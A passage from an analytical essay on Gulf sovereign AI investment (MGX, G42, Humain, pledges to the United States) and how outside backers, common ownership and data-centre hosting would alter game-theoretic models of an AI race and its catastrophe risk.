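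MGX's $100 billion is also a target for the assets it manages, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Rising share prices can help it reach that target without further spending. Saudi Arabia's $40 billion figure is equally unclear. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that PIF has allocated about $40 billion to AI, while The Cairo Review's *Great Power Competition Makes Its Exit as Middle Eastern AI Ambitions Grow* mentions only talks with the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about a fund of that size. If these are the same $40 billion, much of the money may never have left PIF.

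The next table compares yearly sums with the $650 billion that, in early 2026, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to spend on capital projects that year. The figures for the Mubadala, Kuwaiti and Qatari funds come from *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* and include digital infrastructure as well as AI.

| Money | Status | Amount in a year | Share of $650bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, 2025 | Deployed | $12.9bn | 2.0% |
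| Kuwait Investment Authority, 2025 | Deployed | $6bn | 0.9% |
| Qatar Investment Authority, 2025 | Deployed | $4bn | 0.6% |
| MGX's deals | Planned rate | about $10bn | 1.5% |
| Humain's purchase of xAI shares | Paid | $3bn | 0.5% |
| UAE pledge to the United States | Pledge over ten years | $140bn | 22% |
| Saudi pledge to the United States | Pledge, if spread over ten years | $100bn | 15% |

The rows may overlap, because Mubadala helped found MGX and may have put some of its money into it. Even so, the promises are much larger than the spending. At their planned rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of MGX's entire $49 billion first fund in about four weeks, and the estimated $30 billion cost of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi in 17 days. The two pledges together would equal more than a third of the companies' spending, though the pledges also cover other industries.

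The pledges are probably running late as well. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives*, a promotional page, reports just over $100 billion of trade and investment announced since President Trump's visit in May 2025. That is less than one year's share if the pledges were spread evenly, and the announced money has not necessarily been paid.

These sums are far too small for a state trying to dominate AI. They are less helpful in distinguishing the other explanations, since buying access costs much less than competing for dominance. But the three sovereign funds invested $22.9 billion in 2025, less than half a per cent of what Gulf sovereign funds hold. A ruler convinced that AI would soon determine the world's balance of power would probably have invested more.

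MGX could not buy unlimited shares in OpenAI, but any of these funds could have bought more of Alphabet, Microsoft or Nvidia on the stock exchange, and perhaps they did. Large funds often own such shares in ordinary portfolios that nobody labels as AI investments, so the table may understate how much Gulf wealth depends on AI.

### What Gulf leaders say they are buying

Gulf leaders mostly talk about AI as a source of growth. In February 2026, MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, said the firm had made its purchases because it believed in "the AI-enabled acceleration of economic growth", according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026). At the same meeting, Sheikh Tahnoon cited evidence of large gains in revenue and productivity. A year earlier, a deputy chief executive of Mubadala said the fund had put billions into AI because the difficulty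 of building power-hungry networks could turn into big profits, according to The Circuit's *Mubadala poured money into AI because it saw problems to fix* (2025).

Peng Xiao of G42 also gives economic reasons. He said states must make AI their first priority "to move the needle on the GDP" (Essaid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to build ‘agent factory’ to manage self-running AI systems*). At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that the cost of AI would eventually converge on the cost of energy, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported.

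If Peng is right about costs, AI will become something like aluminium, which the UAE already exports. Smelting uses a lot of electricity, so a country with cheap power can sell its energy as metal. Al Kaissi made this comparison in Khaleej Times' *'Build it and they will come'* (2026). Aluminium producers can do well for decades, but none has ever dictated terms to the rest of the world. Someone who expected AI to give the winner a decisive advantage would be unlikely to predict that it would end up costing little more than the electricity used to run it.

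The export plan is still mostly a hope. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) noted that G42 had published no forecast of export revenue for the campus and named no overseas customers. The government also has no official target for replacing energy exports with AI.

Peng and his colleagues describe AI as highly capable. He told an audience in Dubai that "AI can already out-think us" and would very likely do most of people's thinking, Abigael reported. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, said at the same event that a country of about 10 million people could have the impact of one with 50 or 100 million. At the UAE's present output per person, 100 million people would produce about $5.4 trillion a year, less than a fifth of American output. This is a huge ambition for a small country, but the aim is to be rich and influential while other countries remain more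 powerful.

Al Kaissi came closest to making an argument about power. He told Khaleej Times that "capacity is strategy" and warned that anyone who rents computing power or models becomes dependent on someone else. This supports the view that some Emirati officials worry about access. But the warning is odd coming from G42, which needs American permission to buy the chips that make up its capacity.

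Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, played down any wish for independence in his May 2026 speech, published as *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (Al Otaiba, 2026). He denied that the UAE was hedging and compared joining Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, with leaving the oil producers' organisation OPEC. He said that OPEC belonged to an era that was over and that the "new club" was built on AI and trusted partnerships.

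He was speaking in Washington to people whose goodwill his country needs. His claim holds up well for chips but is weaker for models and data centres, because the UAE has committed between $35 billion and $59 billion to data centres in France, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, and the first K2 Think model was based on Alibaba's Qwen.

Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, has talked about tenants, a stock market listing and investments that bring business to Saudi Arabia. In the speeches and interviews discussed here, no one mentions a winner taking everything, and Al Otaiba does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

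Mohammed Alotaibi, a Saudi speaker at the 2025 LEAP technology conference, is an exception because he mentioned a goal of building AGI by 2050. But someone who expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years would be unlikely to set such a distant target.

Investors who don't mention a decisive prize may just be discreet, and their statements about ordinary business can mislead too. At Davos, Peng said that builders were completing about 250 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus every quarter, but nobody appears to have announced the opening of even the first 200 MW. He may have been counting buildings without working chips.

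### Partner, swing state or dependant

Analysts disagree more about how much power the Gulf states' purchases give them than about what they have bought. Chatham House calls the UAE a valued partner rather than a vassal, but admits that aligning with one side also shuts a country out of the other side's technology and markets.

*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* makes the good reply that if the UAE needs American permission to build "sovereign" infrastructure, the United States can withdraw the sovereignty along with the permission. The paper also raises the little-discussed problem of what users reveal to AI systems. An oil company that asks a foreign-run model to improve its trading reveals its production forecasts and hedging plans, and a ministry that uses one to prepare for a crisis reveals which crises it fears. Keeping the computers in Abu Dhabi does not solve this if an American company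 runs them and keeps the records.

Chatham House can still cite the July rule as a sign that the UAE has done better than most dependent states. But a state with a weak negotiating position can get good terms while the other side is willing to be generous, and those terms may not last.

A more flattering view is that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are swing states that side with the United States because it is ahead, and that both superpowers have to court them because they could change sides. If this is true, the Gulf strategy would be closer to a bet on whoever wins the race.

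China has little to offer the Gulf states for now. Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, estimated that Huawei's chips were two to three years behind the best American ones and that China could not yet supply them abroad for gigawatt-scale data centres. The Gulf states therefore gain little leverage by threatening to switch to China. They would gain more if Chinese factories caught up, which Soliman thought might take a few years. By then the Gulf's data centres will be full of American equipment, and moving to Huawei would mean replacing much of it.

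Soliman is more hopeful about the Gulf's position because he thinks the United States and the Gulf need each other. He argues that the United States lacks enough energy and capital for all the data centres it wants, while the Gulf lacks chips and expertise. He expects the region to become the world's third centre of computing power and to install 5 to 10 per cent of new AI chips over the next decade.

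But Soliman's third centre would be commercially and technically tied to American companies. In a shorter paper, Soliman argued that the chip approvals encourage other countries to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. This makes the Gulf useful to Washington but not independent. The dependence is also unequal, because Gulf data centres would stand empty without American chips, while American developers could still grow without Gulf sites, though more slowly.

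The Cairo Review argues instead that cuts to American science under Trump will push Gulf states to build their own AI industries faster, while they keep their American partnerships because those are too expensive to abandon. On this account, buying American technology is a step toward autonomy. Abu Dhabi's decision to train a K2 model from scratch fits this explanation well, but its discussions about an American majority owner for G42 do not, since a country moving toward independence would not normally begin by selling control of its main AI company.

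Phenomenal World (2026) points out that Gulf investors have been putting money into American technology for about two decades, and that only the effort to bring parts of the infrastructure home is new. MGX's shares in OpenAI may therefore continue a habit of investing oil money in whatever American industry is growing fastest. This explanation requires no theory about superintelligence, but it does not account for why Abu Dhabi accepted so many conditions to get chips.

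Prestige probably explains some of the spending, particularly the very large targets. Al Otaiba boasted that the UAE had appointed the world's first AI minister, and officials like to describe the Abu Dhabi campus as the largest outside the United States. But a government that cared mostly about prestige would be reluctant to sell a majority stake in its national champion to foreigners.

Another possible explanation is that AI helps ruling families stay in power. Both countries already use digital systems to watch or control people. Abu Dhabi, for example, has the Falcon Eye camera network, and better models could search its footage. Such systems need far fewer chips than a gigawatt data centre holds. Domestic security might explain why ministries want some machines of their own, but it cannot explain a campus built mainly for American companies.

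### Different deals and a common weakness

A bet on access describes the UAE's strategy better than Saudi Arabia's. Abu Dhabi has given up more for American chips, owns shares in more of the leading developers and may give up its main AI company. It wants to make a profit and is eager to win American favour, and all of its spending is also meant to diversify its economy. The South China Morning Post describes its strategy as partly investing in American frontier companies and partly exporting language models to countries that ChatGPT and its rivals serve poorly.

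Saudi Arabia's spending is easier to explain as industrial policy. Under its 2025 agreements with the United States, American companies would invest in the kingdom as well as receive Saudi money. Oracle promised $14 billion over ten years, while the Saudi developer DataVolt promised $20 billion for American data centres, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. The kingdom has also kept Huawei in the 5G network of its telecoms company, STC, which irritates Washington. If the Saudi government believed its future depended on an American victory in AI, it would have good reason to remove Huawei.

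The two countries would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together. Suppose an American developer would gain $10 billion from one new site in the Gulf, and hosting it would cost either country $2 billion. Together, the countries might hold out for $6 billion and share a profit of $4 billion. If they competed, they might undercut each other until the price fell to just over $2 billion, leaving the developer with almost $8 billion.

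Competition between Gulf governments can also make it harder for them to secure promises. Abu Dhabi might want a guaranteed share of a developer's best models in return for a site, but it will be reluctant to insist if Riyadh would host the machines without any guarantee. Washington can likewise reward whichever government accepts stricter monitoring and make the other wait.

OPEC used to give the Gulf producers a way to avoid this problem with oil, although they often quarrelled over quotas and the UAE has now left. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* observes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building separate AI infrastructure in competition with each other.

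The UAE and Saudi Arabia both want to host the region's computing, and only one of them can be the main centre. A privilege such as G42's exemption is worth more while a neighbour lacks it, so Abu Dhabi has little reason to help Saudi Arabia's Humain get one. The rivalry may also lead each government to announce bigger data centres than its customers need because the other has done so. The two are competing for regional business and status, though their spending can resemble a race for AI supremacy.

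Chatham House suggests that Gulf states could pool their energy to build shared computing infrastructure, and thinks a small group may find it easier to cooperate than the European Union does. Soliman would let each country build quickly first and connect the systems later. His order is realistic, but by the time the systems are connected, both governments will already have agreed terms with Washington and their main American partners.

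Competition between the two countries matters less when computing power is scarce. If American developers want every site they can find, neither country has to undercut the other. Both are at risk if demand slows, because they would then have large data centers to fill and very similar services to sell.

### When a decisive prize is only a bonus

A government can buy AI shares for ordinary reasons and still think there is a small chance of a decisive prize. Suppose that MGX pays $20 billion for the same 1 per cent stakes as in the earlier example, and that the shares are worth $22 billion on average if nobody wins such a prize. If one of the developers does win, MGX's share of the prize is again $100 billion. Let *q* be the chance of such a victory and *h*, as before, the chance that the winner pays. In billions of dollars, the shares are then worth

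(1 − *q*) × 22 + *q* × *h* × 100

The table gives the result for three different beliefs.

| Chance of a decisive victory | Chance that the winner pays | Value of the shares | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $22.0bn | $2.0bn |
| 5% | 50% | $23.4bn | $3.4bn |
| 5% | 10% | $21.4bn | $1.4bn |

An investor with any of these beliefs would buy, so an observer cannot tell from the purchase alone which belief the investor holds. The last row shows that the chance of a decisive victory can make the shares less valuable. In this example, that chance adds to their value only if the winner is more than 22 per cent likely to pay.

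A ruler might still value the extra chance more highly than these averages suggest. If an American company came to dominate the world economy, many of Abu Dhabi's other investments might lose their value, and a payment would then be worth more to the country than the same sum in ordinary times. People insure their houses for a similar reason, even though insurance costs more than it pays out on average. Hosting data centres could provide this kind of insurance if the dominant company felt some loyalty to an old partner.

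We could learn what Gulf rulers expect only from a purchase that loses money on ordinary grounds. Suppose the same shares cost $20 billion but were worth only $18 billion without a decisive prize. A buyer who thought the winner had a 50 per cent chance of paying out would need to put the chance of a decisive victory above about 6 per cent to justify the price. But that buyer might also accept a $2 billion loss to please the American president. If Abu Dhabi sold its majority of G42 at a low price, that could be a similar loss, and a wish for American protection would explain it just as well.

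## What outside investors change in models of an AI race

Most formal models of an AI race include only competitors, usually companies or states, that each want to finish first. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh fund the race, host parts of it and own shares in some of the competitors, but neither appears to be trying to win. Adding such a state to the models changes some of their predictions but not others.

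### Speed, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later ones draw on. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

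A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams, that capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and that nobody knows how capable any team is. If one team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Taking a win from an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

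*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With *μ* = 1, two teams that hate each other (enmity *e* = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A third team raises that chance to 67 per cent. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose total safety.

More information can raise the risk. For the same two enemies, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67 per cent if each knows the other's as well. In this last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so it can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

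The model does not include anyone who gains from several possible winners but runs no team. An investor with equal stakes in every team would collect the same amount whoever succeeded and nothing after a disaster, so it would want total safety. But it could not choose a safety level itself and could only use money, which the model leaves out.

Outside money might still change the number of teams in the model or the enmity between them. If it kept a third team in the race, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. If shareholdings somehow gave each of two teams 2 per cent of the other's success, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.98 and the chance of disaster from 50 to 49 per cent. An investor backing rival teams could therefore increase the risk much more by keeping an extra team in the race than it could reduce it by lowering enmity.

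### A contest with a backer

To include money in a race model, economists often use a contest in which a company's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related contest in its main example and credits economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 work.

Suppose that two companies spend *x* and *y* on a prize of 100. The first expects to make

100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

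Spending one more unit raises its expected winnings by 100*y* / (*x* + *y*)². It keeps spending until that equals 1, the cost of the unit. The companies are identical, so *x* = *y* and the condition becomes 100 / (4*x*) = 1. Each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25.

Now a backer pays 10 per cent of each company's costs and takes 10 per cent of the prize if that company wins. The original owners keep 90 per cent of the same profit. The spending that maximises the whole profit also maximises 90 per cent of it, so each company still spends 25. The same is true for any other share, as long as the backer pays the same fraction of the costs as it takes of the prize.

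If the backer pays 10 per cent of the costs and takes nothing in return, an extra unit of effort costs the company only 0.9. The condition becomes 100 / 4*x* = 0.9, and each company spends about 27.8. Its own share is still 25 and it still wins half the time, so its profit does not change. The backer's 5.6 in total all goes into speeding up the race.

Common owners, by contrast, reduce spending. Suppose that each company gives its rival's profit a weight of 2 per cent because some of the same people own both. Any increase in its expected winnings is an equal loss to its rival, so it counts only 98 per cent of the gain. The condition becomes 98 / (4*x*) = 1, and each spends 24.5. In general, a weight of *w* reduces spending to 25 × (1 − *w*), so a higher *w* has much the same effect as lower enmity.

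The effect of outside money on this contest depends on its terms rather than its amount. MGX appears to have bought its shares at the same price as other investors, which would make its money roughly neutral. Cheap land or electricity for a developer's data centre would be closer to a subsidy.

### Companies short of cash

The neutral result assumes that the companies can each afford to spend 25. Suppose each has only 15. Another unit of spending would raise a company's expected winnings by 100 / 60, or about 1.67, so both would like to spend more. A backer offers each company 10 in return for shares. With 25 to spend and an even chance of winning, each company expects to win 50, so a 20 per cent stake is a fair return for the backer's 10.

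Both companies accept and spend 25 each. The backer breaks even on average, but total spending has risen from 30 to 50. The original owners of each company are worse off. Their expected profit has fallen from 35 to 25, which is 80 per cent of 50, minus the 15 they put in.

The companies accept the money because refusing would leave them worse off. If only one accepts, its chance of winning rises to 62.5 per cent and its owners' expected payoff is 37.5. The company that refuses has an expected payoff of 22.5, compared with 25 if it had also accepted. The "race to the bottom" over Gulf money that Dario Amodei described has the same structure.

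How much Gulf investment speeds up an AI race depends on whether someone else would have supplied the money. Anthropic and OpenAI had plenty of other investors in early 2026 and would probably have spent about as much without Abu Dhabi. In a slump, when other investors had left, the same investment could speed up the race considerably.

A faster AI race may not be more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. With few competitors, extra resources may make the outcome safer because developers can also put more into safety, according to a University of Chicago summary (2026). Above a critical number of competitors, the effect reverses.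 It is unknown whether three or four leading American developers is few enough, so Gulf money could either increase or reduce the risk.

### When shared owners could calm the race

An investor would normally need to own far more than 2 per cent of both companies to produce the 2 per cent weight in the contest. Economists often assume that managers weight each shareholder's total income in proportion to that shareholder's votes. Suppose a fund owns 2 per cent of each of two rivals, and each company's founders own the other 98 per cent of their company and none of its rival.

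The first company's founders have 98 per cent of the votes and receive 98 per cent of its profit, which gives that profit a weight of 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9604. The fund adds 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Of these owners, only the fund shares in the rival's profit, so that profit has a weight of 0.0004. The company therefore values its rival's profit at 0.0004 / 0.9608, or about 0.04 per cent, as much as its own. Each company spends 24.99 instead of 25. The fund would have to own 12.5 per cent of both companies to raise the weight to 2 per cent.

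MGX's known stake in Anthropic is far smaller than that, and the founders can outvote it anyway. The calculation would change if thousands of small investors held the other 98 per cent of both companies and ignored shareholder meetings. A fund with 2 per cent might then be the largest voter in each, and managers might pay attention to it.

Economists disagree about how often shared shareholders weaken competition between companies. Much of the argument concerns American airlines, whose largest shareholders include the same few fund managers. Some researchers found higher fares on routes where the competing airlines had more owners in common. Others attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares rather than their shareholders. It is also unclear how a fund manager with small stakes in hundreds of companies would get an airline to raise a particular fare. An investor would find it at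 least as hard to discreetly tell an AI company to slow down its research.

Amazon is a more plausible common owner than any Gulf fund. It owns about a seventh of Anthropic and has promised OpenAI enough money to buy nearly 6 per cent of it. But Amazon also rents out computing power, so it makes money when developers spend more on computing.

MGX has the same conflict on a smaller scale because it invests in data centres. Suppose an investor owns 2 per cent of both companies in the race and earns a 10 per cent profit on everything they spend. If the companies cut their total spending by $1, their combined profit rises by $1, so the investor gains 2 cents as a shareholder but loses 10 cents as a data-centre owner. Such an investor gains from a faster race whenever its profit margin on the companies' spending is higher than its percentage stake in them.

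Full common ownership would have a large effect on an AI race, but it would not always slow it down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing companies with companies that maximise their joint profit, as they would if the same people owned all of them. Competition can make companies release AI too early when there is an advantage in being first, but it can also make them wait for a rival to do the risky experimenting. A common owner would have reason to correct both problems, and might correct the second by having one of its companies release sooner.

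### What the models of 2026 add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the gap between racing and maximizing joint profit. In the model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the value of all three.

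In Gan's baseline, the racers spend half of their computing power on such research. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 per cent. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tries a starting chance of 25 per cent, which a common rule would cut to about 4 per cent.

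An investor that owned the same fraction of every developer would receive that fraction of their joint payoff, so it would prefer the 69 months. Gan does not include such an investor, but the conclusion follows from the model. In theory, a fund like MGX should therefore be one of the strongest supporters of a slower race, unless its income from data centres matters more to it or it expects to sell its shares before any catastrophe could happen.

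#### The size of the prize

The race in Gan's model slows much more if the prize matters less. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of the developers' potential gains, and they receive the other half whether they win or lose. If the prize's share falls to a quarter, they use only 8 per cent of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 49 per cent.

A similar result holds between governments. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race or pause. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less expected harm from losing control of AI it takes to make a joint pause stable.

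Selling shares to Abu Dhabi slows the race only if it shrinks the prize for the people who choose the speed, so neither result means that such a sale is enough by itself. If OpenAI's investors include a dozen governments but its managers still gain far more from winning than from losing, the prize for those managers has not shrunk. For the same reason, the backer that took 10 per cent of the prize in the contest did not change what either company spent.

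#### A hazard that everyone shares

Each developer in Gan's model counts only its own share of the damage its speed could cause. Fudenberg and Koh reach a less gloomy result in a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two companies can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and both hold back. At risk levels in between, either can happen.

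The companies in that model pay nothing directly to develop AI, so a financier would have no role. A state that hosted several developers' machines and supplied their electricity might be more useful. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their newest capabilities, and such a state would notice if one developer suddenly ran its machines much harder. However, it would not see what the machines were computing or what the same developer was doing elsewhere, such as in Texas.

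A catastrophe would also hurt states that own no AI company, and their losses do not appear in the developers' payoffs. If the UAE's rulers valued the country at only ten years of its output, or about $5.4 trillion, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing it would cost them $54 billion. That is more than twice the $20 billion that MGX said it had gained on Anthropic. A self-interested government in Abu Dhabi should therefore care more about how safely Anthropic works than about its share price, yet MGX does not appear to ask for more safety in any published term of its investments.

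#### The number of competitors

Outside money could keep a struggling developer in business, so it matters whether an extra developer makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two developers to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Bueno de Mesquita et al. also find that spreading the same resources over more companies shifts resources from safety to speed.

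Polborn (2025), in *Competitively irresponsible*, found the opposite a year before he co-wrote that paper with them. In his earlier model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more reduces recklessness. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If that is right, a cautious investor achieves nothing by making a developer more careful if it was careful already. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, more teams can also help when each team knows only its own capability, because mainly weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

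#### States that do not race

None of these 2026 models appears to include a state that funds the race without competing in it. Roussel and his co-authors deliberately limit theirs to two players because so few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors consider a government, but it enters the race with a cautious project of its own.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and a rival that may attack first because it fears what will follow. The leading state tries to prevent the attack by signalling that it will not abuse its power. A Gulf monarchy could not credibly threaten to attack the United States, so the United States would not have this reason to reassure it. But the monarchy might benefit from another country's threat. If Washington wanted to show Beijing that it would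 respect other countries, honouring Emirati shares and supply contracts would be an easy way to start.

An older draft, *IAEA Solution* (2022), describes a race in which the leaders share some of their discoveries with countries that are behind, so that those countries have less reason to enter. This can work even when nobody can check that those countries are keeping their side of the bargain, and under some conditions where paying them to stay out would fail. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, is paying for access to the leaders. American officials presumably see little risk that it will build a frontier model by itself, so they don't need to offer it anything to stay out.

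### Hosting as computing power and as a target

A data centre in Abu Dhabi adds to the racers' capabilities, but by less than its size suggests. One gigawatt would have added 6.7 per cent to American AI compute at the start of 2026. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so developers would progress only about 3 per cent faster even if they used the whole gigawatt for research. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, a rate at which it grows by 6.7 per cent in about 17 days.

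The campus will mostly run models for users, but it could speed up research by freeing computers in the United States for that work. But it adds nothing to the race if the developers would otherwise have built the same capacity elsewhere. Hosting matters most when American sites cannot get electricity.

Hosting can also favour one racer. If a cheap site cuts one company's costs in the contest by 10 per cent and its rival gets no such help, the first company spends 27.7 to its rival's 24.9 and wins 53 per cent of the time. If a government offers the same site to both, its subsidy speeds up the race without changing who is likely to win.

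Every new site is also another place from which someone could steal a model. If a developer keeps its best model at ten sites, each with a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18 per cent. Adding an eleventh site with the same protection raises it to 20 per cent, but one with a 10 per cent chance of theft raises it to 26 per cent.

The theft of an AI model could make the whole race less safe. In the version of Armstrong and his co-authors' race model where every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a thief uses the stolen AI model to cut the lead to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends that countries outside such a project benefit from it, partly so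 that they have less reason to steal models or start racing. A host country that already gets access and rent has less reason to steal than most, but its neighbours may still have strong reasons to do so.

After Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon sites in March 2026, a fourth, in Bahrain, was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Insurance costs have risen sharply. Jesse Marks, the consultant who described digital embassies, suggested in Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) that contracts should let operators move critical systems to an allied country within minutes. Such a clause would protect the developer's work but leave the host with an idle building.

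Iran has also threatened the backers. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and funds in the region against helping AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks. "No finance, equity, land, and energy", he wrote, as EnterpriseAM reported. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had already put G42 on a list of 18 possible targets. A Gulf state can therefore become a target without entering the race, and a model in which only racers can attack one another would omit that risk.

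Distant sites could also affect an agreement between the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals in which the two countries enforce a deal by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. China might find it less dangerous to threaten a campus in the Gulf than one in Virginia, because an attack on American soil would be more likely to start a war. But the threat would do little to deter the United States while the campus held only a few per cent of American computing power.

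### A race model with the Gulf in it

A model that fits the Gulf cases would need a prize that can be divided and a rule for who gets each share. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes something like this as a policy. Companies would develop advanced AI with shareholders from many countries, under rules that make governments less likely to seize the shares. Foreign shareholders in the winning company would then have less to fear from its victory.

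MGX's shares are a small, unplanned version of open global investment. The main weakness is that a winner might not honour foreign claims (the earlier examples used *h* for the chance that it would). *Open global investment comparisons and critique* notes that the proposal relies on secure property rights and on governments not nationalising the companies. Bostrom thinks it should be compared with other feasible options, such as a government crash programme or no plan at all. A foreign shareholder would get even less from a crash programme.

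A model that includes outside investors would need to make access revocable, which gives the supplier a way to demand loyalty. Suppose that American chips and models are worth $20 billion a year to a Gulf state, and that it has a 70 per cent chance of keeping them if it also buys from China and a 95 per cent chance if it doesn't. Dropping its Chinese suppliers would then raise the expected value of its American access by $5 billion a year. A ruler who valued those suppliers at $3 billion a year would drop them, whatever he believed about who would win the race.

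The supplier's demands also change the effect of the backer's money. A neutral fund might invest in both American and Chinese developers, and perhaps reduce the enmity between them very slightly. If the supplier insists that its partners choose a side, their capital makes that side richer and gives the other a new grievance. Gulf money may therefore reduce the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic negligibly while intensifying the competition between Washington and Beijing.

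The same power over chips could in principle slow the race. Gan's common rule limits how developers use computing power, and a government that licenses chips already has some means of enforcing such a limit at foreign sites. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but sets no such limit, and Gan points out that it leaves every developer free to choose its own speed.

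Finally, a model needs to keep the backer's beliefs separate from the racers'. In the simplest contest, each company spends a quarter of the prize, so an observer could multiply one company's spending by four to work out how much that company thinks the prize is worth. The next table does this for each of the earlier cases, all of which have a true prize of 100.

| Case | Each company's spending | Prize an observer would infer |
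|---|---|---|
| No backer | 25 | 100 |
| Backer pays 10% and takes 10% of the prize | 25 | 100 |
| Backer pays 10% and takes nothing | 27.8 | 111 |
| Each company gives its rival's profit a 2% weight | 24.5 | 98 |
| Companies have only 15 each | 15 | 60 |
| The same companies after selling shares at a fair price | 25 | 100 |

The last two rows are the most misleading. Spending rises by two-thirds and the prize seems to grow from 60 to 100, although nobody's views have changed. The extra money comes from an outside investor, whose reasons for paying may have nothing to do with the prize.

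Treating Gulf investment as proof that governments believe in a winner-takes-all prize could also do harm. If officials in Beijing concluded from MGX's purchases that well-informed rulers expected such a prize, they might spend more on their own developers. American officials could then cite the Chinese spending as a reason to go faster.
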